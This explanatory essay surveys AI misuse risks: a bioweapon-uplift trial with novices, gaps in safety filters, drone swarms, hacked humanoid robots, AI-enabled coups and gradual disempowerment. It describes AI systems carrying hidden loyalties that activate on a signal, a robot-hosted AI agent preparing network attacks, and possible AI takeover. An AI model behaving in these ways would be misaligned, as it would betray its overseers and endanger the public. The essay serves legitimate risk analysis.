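An AI system that does exactly what its user asks can still harm the public if that is what the user wants. The user could be a lone terrorist, a criminal gang, a company executive or a head of state. Better control over AI would not remove this danger, because attackers also want tools that obey them. Some defences conflict with each other. For example, restricting access to powerful AI keeps it away from terrorists but makes it easier for a ruler to monopolise.

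### The laboratory trial of novices

Many biosecurity experts fear that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons. A language model can explain an unfamiliar method and suggest why an experiment failed, as an experienced colleague would. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of how much this helps in practice, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' biological safety filters switched off.

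Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instructors on five tasks that represent the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one. To complete the core sequence, they had to succeed at three of the tasks.

| Share completing the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
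| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Parry, Williams and colleagues collected the forecasts from 30 superforecasters and 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Both groups overestimated the novices and the AI.

The result doesn't show that AI made people worse at the work, because two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the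 researchers tracked.

The effect was small partly because much laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to an analysis of the participants' chats by RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI for biological risks, as reported by Homeland Security News Wire. This makes the trial less reassuring about the future, because developers can correct bad advice more easily than they can teach a novice manual skills.

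### Warnings about stronger models

Newer models know much more biology. In a test of laboratory troubleshooting reported in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading virologists averaged 22% on the parts they took, novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves. The novices evidently failed to get the best out of their models. AI still helped novices considerably. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that on eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

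In June 2026, Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, the company treats the model as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

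In one of Anthropic's exercises, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on a plan to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams had specialists in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell their plans from the other three teams' plans, and seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task impossible without the model. The exercise suggests that AI can help trained scientists work outside their field. It is weak evidence about amateurs, because Anthropic also found that people who didn't know how to challenge the model tended to keep its errors in their work.

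The trial and the developers' warnings leave it unclear how dangerous AI is now. The trial tested models that are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst case. It may also have made the work too easy, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials. The developers' warnings concern current models but rest mainly on written tests and plans. Such evidence had led people to expect much more from AI than the trial showed.

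More recent tests haven't closed the gap. The developer Reflection compared its model with the existing model Kimi K3 in a small trial of novices writing plans. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. In December, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, in biology, OpenAI's newest model was highly capable but not a distinct step up from earlier ones. A large laboratory trial with 2026 models would be more informative than any of these tests. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials.

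Biological terrorism has been rare, which is the main reason to doubt that it will become common. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that people who want to commit mass murder seldom have the expertise and resources for it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, but failed to make an effective biological weapon before killing 13 people with nerve gas in 1995.

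Dario Amodei worries that AI will give skill to people who already have the motive to do harm. Suppose 10,000 people want to cause an epidemic and one in 10,000 of them could do it, so the expected number of capable attackers is one. AI that made success 1.4 times as likely would raise that number to 1.4, and AI that made it 100 times as likely would raise it to 100. The trial is some evidence against a hundredfold increase for novices using 2025 models, but almost none against one for trained scientists using later models. An epidemic would put everyone at risk, especially people without good health care.

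### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Attackers and defenders in computer security can use the same AI. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect every machine. But software companies can search their own code for flaws before they release it, and they can send one fix to millions of computers.

Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and the defender's AI finds 95 of them. If an attacker's AI has an independent 50% chance of finding each of the other five, it has about a 97% chance of finding at least one. If both sides use the same model, the attacker's AI will tend to miss the same flaws, so the program may be fairly safe once everyone has installed the fixes. Defenders therefore benefit most when they get the best model first and fix their systems quickly.

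Anthropic tries to give defenders a lead by limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and selling a tool based on it that scans code for flaws. The lead may be short, because in one of the UK hacking tests a freely downloadable model was less than seven months behind a leading company's. Software companies can repair a lot in seven months, but a hospital with old equipment may not be able to. In a September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic also wrote that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Hospitals, local governments and small businesses are the most exposed, along with the people who depend on them.

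Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. Once a software company has written a fix, copying it costs almost nothing, but a vaccine has to go through safety trials and manufacturing, and an epidemic can spread widely in that time. AI could help design vaccines faster, but it would speed up the trials and manufacturing much less.

Preventing an attack is therefore more important in biology than in computer security. AI companies use filters called classifiers to block dangerous questions and answers. These also block legitimate work, because the same knowledge can help make a weapon or a vaccine, as a Google DeepMind employee told The Irish Times in *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company at first blocked almost all biology questions to its Fable 5 model. Anthropic often can't tell what a user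 intends. Scripps News reports that the company found about 35 potentially worrying research efforts in 30 days of activity but could not be certain whether the people involved meant harm.

The filters have also had gaps. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one category of dangerous request when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout.

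Companies that make synthetic DNA can provide a second barrier by checking what customers order. Gammack, who runs one of these companies, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the checks in the United States are largely voluntary. Most compare an order with a list of known dangers, which works less well if AI helps to design something unfamiliar. An American standard that took effect on 13 October 2026 calls for companies to check what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that eleven days before that date, the government still had not published its promised guidance on how to do this.

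Governments and AI companies are also paying for defensive research. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. For now, AI probably helps attackers less in biology than in hacking, because they still have to succeed in a laboratory. If AI or robots removed that obstacle, defenders would find it much harder to catch up in biology than in computer security.

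### Many cheap machines

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Small drones are more dangerous to the public than the robots that set sprint records, which would make poor weapons because they are expensive and prone to falling. An attacker can send many small drones, and Ukraine's wartime output shows that factories and workshops can make them in huge numbers. The need for trained operators limits how many piloted drones an attacker can use, but autonomy would remove that limit.

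The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model during the First World War that explains why numbers matter so much. If every machine on each side can fire at every machine on the other, then:

strength of a force = q × N²

Here N is the number of machines and q is how quickly each one destroys its opponents. N is squared because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A force of 1,000 cheap machines is as strong as 100 machines that are each 100 times as effective. If the better machine costs more than ten times as much, the cheap ones are the better buy. Real battles fit this model only loosely, since terrain, surprise and supplies also matter.

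The arithmetic is simpler for an attack on civilians, because they don't fire back. If a city's defences stopped 95% of drones, a single drone would probably fail, but about 50 out of 1,000 would get through. More would if the defenders ran out of ammunition.

Militants and states already use AI to develop weapons. The Irish Times cites University of Cambridge research that found the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram had used several companies' chatbots for combat operations and weapons engineering. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic found attempts to write code linked to missiles, armed drones and other conventional weapons, including six cases tied to users in China, Russia and Yemen. Although these cases show that armed groups want AI's help, they are not evidence that anyone has used AI to build a large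 autonomous force.

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines don't panic or take revenge, and that they could kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. This may be true of a well-tested weapon in a responsible army. But where one soldier might mistake a wedding for a military convoy, a thousand drones with the same software could all make that mistake on the same day. Defenders can also buy cheap machines, though these are more likely to protect a military base than a village. The people most at risk live near front lines or under governments that might use the weapons on them.

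Attackers could also take over machines that other people have bought. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) examined the hardware, software and network traffic of the Unitree G1, a humanoid already on sale, and found critical weaknesses alongside some sophisticated protection. A companion study, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), reports that the robot sent sensor data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. The study also showed that an AI agent running on the robot could begin preparing an attack on other computers.

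Mayoral-Vilches works for a robot security company, so he benefits from concern about the problem. Neither demonstration involved making the robot hurt anyone. A hacked humanoid would be clumsy and have a limited battery, and a healthy adult could usually get away from it, though a frail person in a care home might not. The danger would also grow with sales, because identical robots share the same weaknesses, and an attacker who learned to control one might be able to control thousands. At present the studies are better evidence of a threat to privacy and computer networks than of a physical threat.

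### AI in place of soldiers and officials

A government that wants to use force illegally needs people to carry out its orders. In August 1991, a coup attempt in the Soviet Union collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

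The need for many helpers also makes a plot hard to keep secret. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot involving 300 people has about a 95% chance of exposure:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

With ten people and a large number of obedient machines, the chance falls to less than 10%.

Davidson, of Forethought, and his co-authors think an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI companies. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes. Plotters could take over AI systems in the existing armed forces, or a private group could build its own robotic force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks on power, with no single day on which a coup took place.

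Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that include technical tests and rules for the companies and governments that control AI. The table lists each safeguard with the danger it most directly addresses.

| Danger | How it could help plotters | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI is loyal to an institution's leader | It carries out orders that people would refuse | Rules against misuse, and principles for how governments use AI |
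| AI has a secret loyalty | It appears to serve everyone but obeys whoever planted the loyalty during development | Audits of the systems, and several independent suppliers for critical work |
| A few people have exclusive access | They can plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who opposes them | Access for several separate groups, and more government oversight of AI companies |

Using several suppliers is perhaps the most practical of these safeguards, since a hidden loyalty in one company's system would not affect the others. It would fail if all the suppliers copied the same flawed model. Audits are harder, because a system with a secret loyalty could behave perfectly until it received a signal.

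Two of the safeguards have serious drawbacks. Wider access to superhuman hacking or weapons design would make a coup harder but terrorism easier. A sensible compromise would be to share such systems with courts, legislatures and rival companies but not with the public. A military AI could also refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should, but somebody would have to decide what counts as illegal, and a system that can refuse its commanders is also harder for them to correct when it is wrong.

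Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the strongest evidence for the argument is historical. The evidence that governments want to use AI for repression is better. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic found activity it linked to government actors in China and Iran, including efforts to monitor dissidents and people living abroad. But states have long watched their opponents, and these governments already have plenty of people willing to do it.

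To stage a coup, plotters might need only enough machines to defeat the soldiers who stayed loyal to the government, and drones could do that before humanoid robots could run a factory. This weakens the main counterargument, which is that robots are still so limited that plotters will need human help for a long time. Rival companies and foreign governments with similar AI could also resist, unless one group had a large lead.

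A coup by people could also make a takeover by the AI more likely. According to a reply in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, plotters who had sidelined other people would have to trust the AI and could not easily use human staff to control it. The public is most exposed where courts are weak and leaders already command the army personally. In a stable democracy, the danger depends more on who controls the AI that the armed forces and civil service come to use.

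### When states and firms no longer need people's labour

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even if no one plots to seize power, people could steadily lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them. Companies now have to pay workers and attract customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did the work, those institutions would have less reason to serve people. Each decision to use AI could make sense for the company or ministry that made it, and no single advance in AI would have to be dramatic.

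Workers' power to strike shows how the process could work. A general strike threatens most of a government's tax revenue if people produce 60% of the country's output, but only about a twentieth if machines produce 95%. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the worst outcome of the same process, in which people lose their jobs and can't afford what they need to survive.

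Economic history is somewhat reassuring about jobs. The share of American workers in farming fell from around 40% in 1900 to about 2% now, but most people found other work because machines also created jobs that machines could not do. Even if AI were better at everything, people might keep some jobs as long as computing power was scarce enough that companies saved it for more valuable tasks. But those jobs might not pay a living wage. Horses could still pull carts after engines arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the early twentieth century to about 3 million by 1960.

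Historical evidence is also mixed on whether governments respect people because they need their labour. 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* suggests that democracies were able to flourish after the Industrial Revolution because countries needed educated citizens to stay competitive, and that AGI could reverse this. But India became a democracy when most of its people were farmers, and the Soviet Union industrialised as a dictatorship. Economic value may help people win and keep political rights, but these cases show that it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

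Unlike horses, people who lose their jobs in a democracy can still vote, and they could elect a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they receive a large share of public spending, partly because they vote in large numbers. Norway has done something similar with oil, taxing it heavily and saving much of the money in a public fund, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Several other oil-rich states have remained autocracies because their rulers could pay for an army and buy support without relying on taxes from their people.

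Voters might also slow AI down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost their power. Mass unemployment would be hard to miss, and could lead to strikes, new laws or lower demand for AI companies' products. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power without noticing, but it is less reassuring if each country fears falling behind its rivals if it slows down.

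The reply from democratic politics also assumes that leaders will keep accepting election results. A leader who ignores an election today risks losing the workers, soldiers and tax revenue her government runs on, but she would risk much less if AI supplied them. Voters would therefore do better to secure public ownership, taxes and legal limits while governments still depend on people for work, military service and revenue.

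Even successful reforms might protect only some people. A democracy with large AI companies could tax them and share the money among its citizens. A garment worker in Bangladesh who lost her job to robots in another country would have no vote in that country, and her own government might have no AI company to tax.
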